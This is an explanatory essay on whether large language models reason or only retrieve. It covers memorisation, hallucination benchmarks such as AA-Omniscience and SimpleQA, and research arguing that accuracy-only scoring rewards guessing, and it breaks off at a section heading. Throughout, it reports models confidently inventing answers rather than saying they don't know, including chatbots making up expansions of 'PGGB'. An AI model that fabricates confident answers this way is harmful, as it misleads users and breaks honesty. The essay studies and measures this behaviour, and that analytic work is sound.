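# Do large language models reason or only retrieve? The evidence from hallucination, self-checking, document retrieval and output formats

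## What it means to reason, to recall and to hallucinate

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People disagree about how these models produce their answers. Some think a model only retrieves, meaning that it reproduces material from its training, perhaps scrambled, and can neither work anything out nor reflect on what it has written. Others think models reason at least some of the time. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but a good part of it is about words, because "retrieve" covers several different processes and people use "reason" for anything from finishing a sum to thinking like a human being.

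### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in layers. The text passes through these layers in numerical form.

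Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. To make the model useful to people, developers then train it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to outputs that people preferred or that an automatic checker marked correct. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write a chain of thought, a series of written steps before the answer. Developers call a model with long training of this kind a reasoning model, but the label is not evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

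Language models learn facts by being trained to predict text, not by having people enter them. Training pushes the weights to somehow encode Paris because that helps the model predict the token after "The capital of France is". Recall means producing something that the weights came to store in training. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, and recall is generating the object when the prompt supplies the other two.

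Language models seem to store most facts across several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested two open models of about eight billion weights on prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". One layer at a time, they replaced the model's internal activity for "Angela Merkel" with its activity for "Bill Gates", until replacing any of the remaining layers would lose the answer "German". Most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them, and for most facts at least one other set of layers could also produce the answer.

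A database also gives the same answer however the query is worded. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models do too. They followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, and tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a fact the model could produce in one format should appear in any other format it could already handle. In 47.9% of the testable cases, the fact did not appear when expected. The direction in which a fact is stated also matters. According to research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026), further training on "A is B" does not teach a model "B is A".

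Stored facts can also go out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of Argentina's men's football team, who were world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model trained before that final still stores the old answer. When a question includes a date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes recall as a selection among competing stored answers. Even plain recall therefore takes a fair amount of computation, so "looking something up" is a poor description of it, though the computation does not make it reasoning.

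### Three meanings of "retrieve", and one alternative

In 1954, the US Supreme Court struck down racial segregation in public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. A model asked for the year of that decision could arrive at the right answer in at least four ways.

**Repeating memorised text.** Lawyers cite the case as "347 U.S. 483 (1954)", and this string appears in so many documents that a model may simply repeat it from memory. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use "memorization" only for this near-exact reproduction, which usually fails when the wording changes more than slightly.

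Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how common memorisation is. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This means multiplying 50 probabilities together, so even a 90% chance for each token gives only about a 0.5% chance of getting the whole run right (0.9⁵⁰). They counted a probability of 0.1% or more as successful extraction. Across 200 books and 14 models, most models had not memorised most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could produce a nearly perfect copy from the first few words. Models therefore do sometimes copy text from their training data, but whether a given output is copied has to be checked case by case.

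**Recalling the fact from the weights** means producing the year from what the model learned in training, without reproducing a particular sentence. A model that can do this can also answer "When did the Warren Court rule against segregated schools?", though that wording may never have appeared in its training data. For an obscure ruling, the weights may store the fact weakly or not at all, and the model may instead give a year that is merely plausible for such a case.

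**Fetching a document.** When a question is asked, software outside the model searches a database or the web and puts the court's opinion into the prompt. The model's weights need not hold the year. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system fetches documents this way and has the model answer with them in its prompt. The term "document retrieval" fits this process best because it is the only kind of "retrieval" that actually fetches something.

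**Reasoning to the answer.** If the model cannot recall the year of *Brown* and has no document, it may still recall that Earl Warren became Chief Justice in October 1953 and that the court decided the case in May of his first term. A term begins in October and runs into the following year, so the model can work out that the ruling came in May 1954.

All four routes lead to 1954, so the answer alone doesn't show which one was taken. Changing the question can. If the question stipulates that Warren took office in October 1955 and keeps everything else the same, following the steps gives 1956, while the memorised citation still gives 1954.

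### What counts as reasoning

Reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that the answer depends on and that also apply to new problems, and both conditions can be tested.

An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on an intermediate step by changing the step and checking whether the answer changes. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Researchers found internal activity representing Texas and replaced it with activity representing California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had merely stored "Austin" as the reply to that question, changing the state should have made no difference.

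Reading the chain of thought is a weaker check, since a model can write steps that played no part in producing its answer. When Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, Anthropic found cases in which it described a calculation but the researchers could find no sign inside the model that any had taken place. Higher accuracy when a model writes more is also weak evidence of reasoning, because some of the improvement comes from better recall. Elhelo and colleagues disabled the components that a model used to recall a fact in one question format, and writing a chain of thought largely restored the answer, in part because the model then used the components for other formats.

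Researchers can test whether a model's ability carries over to new problems by changing familiar ones. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how this works for mathematics questions. If a small edit alters the meaning of a question, a model that reasons should change its answer, while a model that relies on memory may repeat the old one. If the question is only paraphrased, the reasoning model should give the same answer, but the memorising model may get it wrong. Entirely new problems are a stronger test. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) points out that chess supplies them easily, because there are roughly 10⁴³ legal positions and a game often leaves the known ones after a few moves.

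New problems matter because training data is so large that it often contains the test questions, which researchers call contamination. A model trained on the exact questions may be repeating the answers. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model trained on thousands of similar questions may be using practised pattern-matching, much as a pupil who has done 10,000 near-identical sums no longer has to think about the next one.

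Nwadike and colleagues use a stricter definition, which treats reasoning as a search. The system computes a first state s₁ = f₁(x) from a problem x, then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, until a state meets some condition for being finished. They consider this a search because earlier results determine both the next step and the stopping point. Going from Dallas to Texas to Austin would hardly qualify, because it always takes two steps.

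Their standard also explains why a chain of thought could matter. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive operations it can perform before it emits a token. Writing an intermediate result into the text lets the next pass start from it, so the model can take more steps on a harder problem. They cite a theoretical result that, under idealised conditions, a model with enough written steps can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer could do in that number of steps. This result is not evidence that a model does so on a given question.

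Whether any of this resembles human thought is a separate question, which Song, Han and Goodman (2026) call controversial and leave open in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They also distinguish models that fail a task outright from models that succeed but then fail when someone rewords the question. This distinction is useful because having an unreliable method is still different from having none.

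### Where the "only retrieves" view comes from

The best-known slogan for the view, that a language model is a "stochastic" (random) parrot, is older than ChatGPT. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that language pairs form with meaning, and a model trained on text gets only the form. On this account, the model has no intention to communicate and no picture of its reader, so people supply whatever meaning they find in its output.

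This claim concerns meaning more than problem-solving, and a system could in principle lack communicative intent and still carry out a valid derivation. The artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, called the analogy "increasingly contested" and noted that Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, two of the paper's authors, had published updates on it that year.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) argues that models perform "universal approximate retrieval". The retrieval is approximate because a model rebuilds a likely completion word by word and cannot guarantee an exact copy of what it has seen, whereas a database returns the record it holds. On this account, the same process produces both invention and error. Kambhampati recommends using models to generate ideas for a separate, reliable program to check, but he denies that they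 do principled reasoning or can dependably criticise their own guesses.

His main evidence came from planning puzzles. GPT-4 solved about 30% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, and its score fell sharply when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions, although ordinary planning software had no trouble with the disguised versions. By the changed-problem test, this result counts against GPT-4 on those puzzles. His broader conclusion also depends on a strict standard, under which a good guess doesn't count as reasoning unless the system can also establish that it is correct, and on the premise that nothing in the training of these models would lead anyone to expect reasoning.

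That second premise has weakened. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning can emerge from next-token prediction alone if the training data has a certain structure of overlapping sequences. According to the paper, models string together precise steps on well-structured tasks and fall back on pattern recognition where the next step is ambiguous. Kambhampati was also writing in March 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.

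The parrot argument's warning about fluency holds whichever side is right. Training rewards probable text, and a false sentence such as "The court decided the case in 1956" is as fluent as the true one. Readers tend to credit fluent prose with thought because they are used to it coming from someone who means it. Fluency is therefore no evidence of reasoning, and a fluent mistake does not show that a model never reasons.

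### Hallucination, and two ways to be wrong

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false, or that the source it was given does not support. The first fault is a factual error, and the second is unfaithfulness, where the answer contradicts the supplied documents or goes beyond them. Either can occur without the other. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling the two factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination.

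Suppose someone gives a model a document that misprints the date of *Brown* as 1955, and asks for the year of the case. The model could be faithful to the document and answer 1955, or give the true year, 1954. Which answer is a mistake depends on what the person wanted, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) builds its account around that dependence. It argues that before calling something a hallucination, one must say what counts as the truth, what part of it the model could see, and which source takes priority if two conflict.

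They define hallucinations as false claims only, so they do not count claims whose truth is unknown. Older research on summaries counted any addition that the source did not support, even a correct one. Two studies can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same outputs, and a rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

A model can also abstain (decline to answer), for example by saying "I don't know". Abstaining avoids a false statement but sometimes withholds a true one. How well a model could choose between answering and abstaining depends on its calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much, for example if it is always 50% confident and is right half the time.

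Besides supplying documents, developers can restrict the form of an answer. At each step of generation, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format, such as a "year" field that accepts only four digits. It can guarantee that the field contains four digits, but not that the year is correct.

The claim that models only retrieve and cannot reflect thus breaks up into questions that need different kinds of evidence:

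- How often do models state falsehoods when they answer from memory, and why do they guess when they could abstain?
- Do their answers change correctly when someone alters a familiar problem?
- Inside the model, does an answer depend on intermediate steps or on a stored reply?
- Can a model solve a problem whose solution nobody had yet written down?
- Can it find and repair its own mistakes without outside help?
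- Do fetched documents keep legal research tools and news chatbots from giving false or unfaithful answers?
- Does a fixed output format cost accuracy, and does that change when the model also has documents to work from?

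## How often models invent facts when they answer from memory

One way to measure how often a model invents facts is to ask it hard factual questions without giving it documents or web access, and let it say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this with a benchmark (a standard test) called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which the company published in November 2025. Version 1.1 replaced it in October 2026.

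### What the test asks

The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where language models are increasingly used and people need exact facts. One sample question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Another asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

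An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, a question about which contract case addressed remoteness of damage had too many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a 2020 Privy Council case. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because that tests knowledge of a web page, not of Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult, so models should invent facts less often in everyday use, where most questions are easier. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results may not apply to other languages.

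In a "closed-book" test like this, the model gets no documents, search or other tools. The questions require little reasoning, so a right answer nearly always has to come from recall. Recall matters even for the many chatbots that can now search the web, because a model needs some knowledge to search well, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement. If a user asks about "MCP" and clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, a search for "Multi Client Persistence" won't help.

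Each question follows an instruction telling the model to give only the answer, or to say that it doesn't know, because doing so is better than giving a wrong answer. The instruction doesn't include the number of points deducted for a wrong answer.

A second model then sorts the replies into four classes. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply stating that the model doesn't know the answer counts as not attempted, even if it also mentions a couple of possible answers. In one example given to the grader, "1.5" counts as incorrect because the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library. So a few of the test's "hallucinations" are incomplete answers that most people wouldn't call inventions.

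Jackson and colleagues chose a Gemini model as the grader because it agreed with human graders more often than the alternatives they tried. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The switch changed most models' scores on the company's Intelligence Index by less than a point, but that index averages several tests, so the effect on this test may have been larger.

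For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed "saturated" questions, which models had come to answer too reliably to help distinguish good models from weaker ones. It also removed the 600 questions it had made public, which could have entered training data, then added new questions and fixed ambiguous ones. The set shrank to 3,000 questions. Models score about two points lower on average on the new version, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores from the two versions directly.

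### How the scoring works

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Jackson and colleagues define three figures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, called the Omniscience Index, adds 1 for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong answer, and counts an abstention or a partially correct answer as 0. It can range from −100 to 100.

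The hallucination rate measures how often, among the questions a model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The denominator leaves out every correct answer, so the rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are false. Two hypothetical models, each answering 1,000 questions, show how much difference this makes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
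| Correct | 600 | 400 |
| Incorrect | 340 | 60 |
| Abstained | 60 | 540 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 340/400 = 85% | 60/600 = 10% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 340/940 = 36% | 60/460 = 13% |
| Net score | 26 | 34 |

Model A answers most questions correctly despite its hallucination rate of 85%. The rate is high because Model A rarely declines to answer when it can't answer correctly. The share of attempted answers that are wrong, 36% for Model A and 13% for Model B, is a better measure of how far to trust an answer that a model gives.

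The hallucination rate also stays the same no matter how many easy questions a test contains. If we add 1,000 questions that Model A always gets right, its accuracy rises to 80%, its net score rises to 63, and its errors per attempted answer fall to 18%, but its hallucination rate is still 85%. Removing saturated questions lowers accuracy and the net score but barely changes the hallucination rate.

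Model B wins on net score because the formula subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might subtract only half a point, which would give Model A 43 and Model B 37. The ranking changes at a penalty of about 0.7 points. Half a point may be too much for someone who will check every answer anyway, but a lawyer who puts an invented case into a court filing loses far more than one correct citation is worth.

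Jackson and colleagues consider a lighter penalty because a model can score 0 by refusing every question, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models in their first results. No real model came close to this, and even the one that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions. The problem is worse in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where AA-Omniscience has a weight of 15%. Accuracy counts for 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%, so a model that never answered would get a third of the credit available for AA-Omniscience.

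### What current models score

In November 2025 only three models had a net score above zero, and the best of them, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. With that accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon, a slightly older Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. The newer question set is harder, so the change of version can't explain the improvement.

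For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got 68 right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22 wrong.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, first version | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

The model with the most correct answers also guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. Leaving partial answers aside, about a quarter of Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, against about 7% of Carbon's. Argon was more cautious still, with wrong answers to at most about 4 questions in 100, but its net score of no more than 46 means it answered fewer than half correctly.

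OpenAI's models since GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, have tended to combine high accuracy with a high hallucination rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 59%. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%.

A year earlier, Artificial Analysis found at launch that the three models with the lowest hallucination rates were all Anthropic's, and that the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. Google has since gone from one of the highest rates to the lowest, which suggests that a model's tendency to guess depends heavily on how its developer trains it.

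Making models bigger does not seem to be enough to stop them inventing facts. Among models whose developers publish their size, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported at launch, 26%, but Jackson and colleagues found that it got only 16% of the questions right. General ability doesn't reliably predict performance on AA-Omniscience either. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and one of OpenAI's open models did well on the Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability, but badly on AA-Omniscience, while Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse.

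AA-Omniscience hardly requires reasoning, so it can't show that a model reasons. But it has some bearing on whether models only retrieve, because it tests a modest kind of reflection, which is whether a model can tell the questions it can answer from those it can't. Carbon seems able to do this, at least partly. If it had declined questions at random, its answers would have been no more accurate than if it had attempted every question. But about 93% of its answers were right, while no model on the list got more than 68% of the whole set right. Carbon must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. It may detect that a particular fact is missing, or it may have learned in training which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. The scores can't show which explanation is correct.

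Artificial Analysis also reports a result that compares recall with reasoning more directly. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, half of which call for reasoning and half for knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. If models could only recall, it would be surprising for them to do worse on the knowledge questions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two halves may not be equally hard, and the questions are public, so some of the answers could have been in the training data.

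### Why other tests rank models differently

Several other organisations publish rankings for hallucination or factual accuracy, and a model near the top of one can be well down another. Part of the reason is arithmetic. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google researchers selected and corrected from SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test. It too is closed-book, but it ranks models by an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. With no partial answers, the F1 score is twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the questions asked and the questions attempted. For the two invented models this gives:

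- Model A: 1,200 / (1,000 + 940) = 62%
- Model B: 800 / (1,000 + 460) = 55%

Model A now comes out ahead, though neither model has changed a single answer.

The two scores also differ in how much they reward guessing. Answering a question improves the net score, on average, whenever the model has a better than even chance of being right. It improves F1 whenever that chance is more than half the model's current F1, so Model A would gain by guessing whenever it had more than a 31% chance of being right. Jackson and colleagues set their penalty partly because they thought scores like F1 did too little to discourage guessing.

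Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, instead measures how faithful models are to a document, rather than their factual accuracy. It gives a model a document and asks for a summary based only on that text. Another model checks whether the document supports the summary, and Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail. A model that knows very little can do well because everything it needs is in the document, while one that adds a correct date from memory can fail. Vectara's percentages also need not resemble those from AA-Omniscience, because Vectara divides by all the summaries, including those that pass.

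Google's FACTS leaderboard averages accuracy over four kinds of task: answering from memory, answering with web search, answering questions about images, and writing answers based on a supplied document. A model that searches well can therefore make up for poor recall, and its overall rank may hide a weakness in one of the four. The ranking uses accuracy, so abstaining on a memory question scores no better than answering it wrongly, and Argon's caution would not help it there.

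Even within AA-Omniscience, the ranking of models changes with the subject. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. The overall table would have misled a company choosing a model to answer medical questions.

A model has no single hallucination rate. We can interpret a percentage only if we know how hard the questions were, whether the model had documents to work from, what the graders counted as a fault, and what they divided by. For example, the same set of replies from Fable 5.1 gives a rate of 22% of all questions, about 24% of the answers it gave, or about 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

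## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Claude Fable 5.1 guessed on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer, although it could have replied "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) attributes such guessing to pretraining and to the tests developers use to compare models. Pretraining makes some false statements probable even when every sentence in the training data is true. The guessing then survives later training because the tests give full marks for a correct guess and none for "I don't know". Three of the paper's four authors have worked at OpenAI.

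In their opening example, from November 2025, they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude made up the name of an investment fund.

### From writing statements to judging them

The first part of the argument links writing true statements to recognizing them. A model that has learned the full range of true statements on a subject can also be used to identify false ones, because we can look up the probability it gives to any statement and call the improbable ones false. If the training data don't contain enough information to tell true statements from false ones, this test must fail, so the model can't reliably write true statements either.

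Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements, V, and errors, E. The training data contain only valid statements. After pretraining, the model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

The judging task is a true-or-false test. Half of its items come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are random picks from E. The model counts as labelling a statement "valid" if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "invalid" otherwise. The share of items it labels wrongly is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". Theorem 1 is then:

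err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In words, a model generates errors at least twice as often as it misjudges statements, less two corrections that are usually small.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. If the model labels an error as valid, it must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the model labels valid statements as invalid, it has given each of them at most 1/|E|, or at most |V|/|E| in total, which may be far less than they have in the training data. In a calibrated model, the missing probability goes to errors.

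The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from a weak form of calibration. For the group of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between the group's total probability under the model and its total under the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the group too much or too little probability, rescaling the whole group's probability would fit the training text better, and pretraining makes this sort of adjustment.

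For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid and gets half the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

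A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would give all its probability to a reply that is much rarer in the training data, so δ would be close to 1 and the theorem would set no useful lower limit on the model's error rate.

### Patterns and one-off facts

Pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unclosed, because spelling and brackets follow patterns that recur throughout the training data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced the preprint, compares this with sorting photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled pictures, but no algorithm can learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photo.

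Kalai and colleagues treat arbitrary facts as questions whose answers are random and independent, so that one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Their Theorem 3 uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

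where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, 364 in the case of birthdays. Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and there are a billion training examples. The two middle terms then come to about half a percentage point each, so a calibrated model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%. With only a million examples the term containing N is about 12 points, and the guarantee is much weaker.

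A model could memorise a fact after one sighting, so the unavoidable errors fall on facts it never saw. The share of facts seen only once can be used to estimate how much is missing from the data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that did not appear at all. Kalai and colleagues' supplementary proof relies on the fact that an answer absent from the data cannot affect training. We can therefore imagine someone drawing that answer at random after training has finished, and no training method could anticipate the draw.

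Adding some examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve this. A calibrated model gives that reply to a question as often as the training data does, which depends on what the writers knew and not on what the model has learned. In the remaining cases, it has learned that the answer should be a date but not which date, so it guesses without recalling a stored fact or reasoning towards one.

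Facts that appear only once in the training data explain only some hallucinations. As the theory predicts, models rarely get capital cities or Einstein's birthday wrong, but they are notorious for inventing references, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be at fault here, because it stores titles less reliably than a database does. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of a poor model. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. Models process tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer, one. Some hallucinations are therefore failures to work something out,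 and intermediate steps can prevent them.

### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, but accuracy scoring discourages it. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a guess at someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

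Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on the company's SimpleQA test and found that o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. They also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its scoring guide may still rank an abstention below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails.

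The traditional remedy, familiar from school examinations, is to subtract L points for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is q − L(1 − q). Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when

q − L(1 − q) > 0, which rearranges to q > L/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues call L/(1 + L) the threshold, t. The table below applies the rule to a model that is 80% likely to be right.

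| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | Abstain |

AA-Omniscience's net score uses L = 1. Giving t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive as a penalty of L for wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. No single penalty suits every question, and a hidden one favours either models that guess or models that abstain, depending on its size, as Models A and B showed. A model given the penalty could in principle do well at any level. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge. When the researchers instructed both OpenAI models to answer every question,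 GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

### The experiment on SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) presents SimpleQA, a test designed to show whether models "know what they know". It has 4,326 questions, each with one correct answer, and replies are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When OpenAI released the test in October 2024, heise online's *SimpleQA* reported scores of around 40% for GPT-4o and o1-preview, and The Decoder reported that every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. Although the test records abstentions, developers often quote only the accuracy figure.

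In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran all the questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to test whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) With this method, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it says "I don't know".

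They first asked the questions without mentioning any scoring rule, then again with the rule stated. Each cell in the table gives the plain model's average score, then its score with the consistency check.

| | L = 0, rule hidden | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule hidden | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
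| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rule is hidden and wrong answers carry no penalty, the consistency check lowers every model's score because it makes the model withhold some correct answers. It also reduces the share of wrong answers, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. These shares are the gap between the scores in the two hidden-rule columns, since the answers are the same in both. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check.

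When the prompt states the scoring rule, the method helps every model at every penalty tested. But the gain at L = 0, where errors carry no penalty, comes from a different procedure. Because the prompt told the model never to abstain, Kalai and colleagues had it choose the better of its two answers instead of checking that they agreed. At L = 1, the original check helps even with the rule hidden, so the penalty alone is enough to make abstaining worthwhile. Stating the rule also lets the same model stop abstaining at L = 0.

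Stating the rule also improved the plain models at L = 1, most of all Grok 4, which went from 0.02 to 0.22. They remained badly overconfident when the penalty for errors was higher. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered at L = 3, and on fewer than 90% at L = 9. Newer models may well do better. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience, a different test, would give a positive score even at L = 9.

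### Whether models follow a stated penalty

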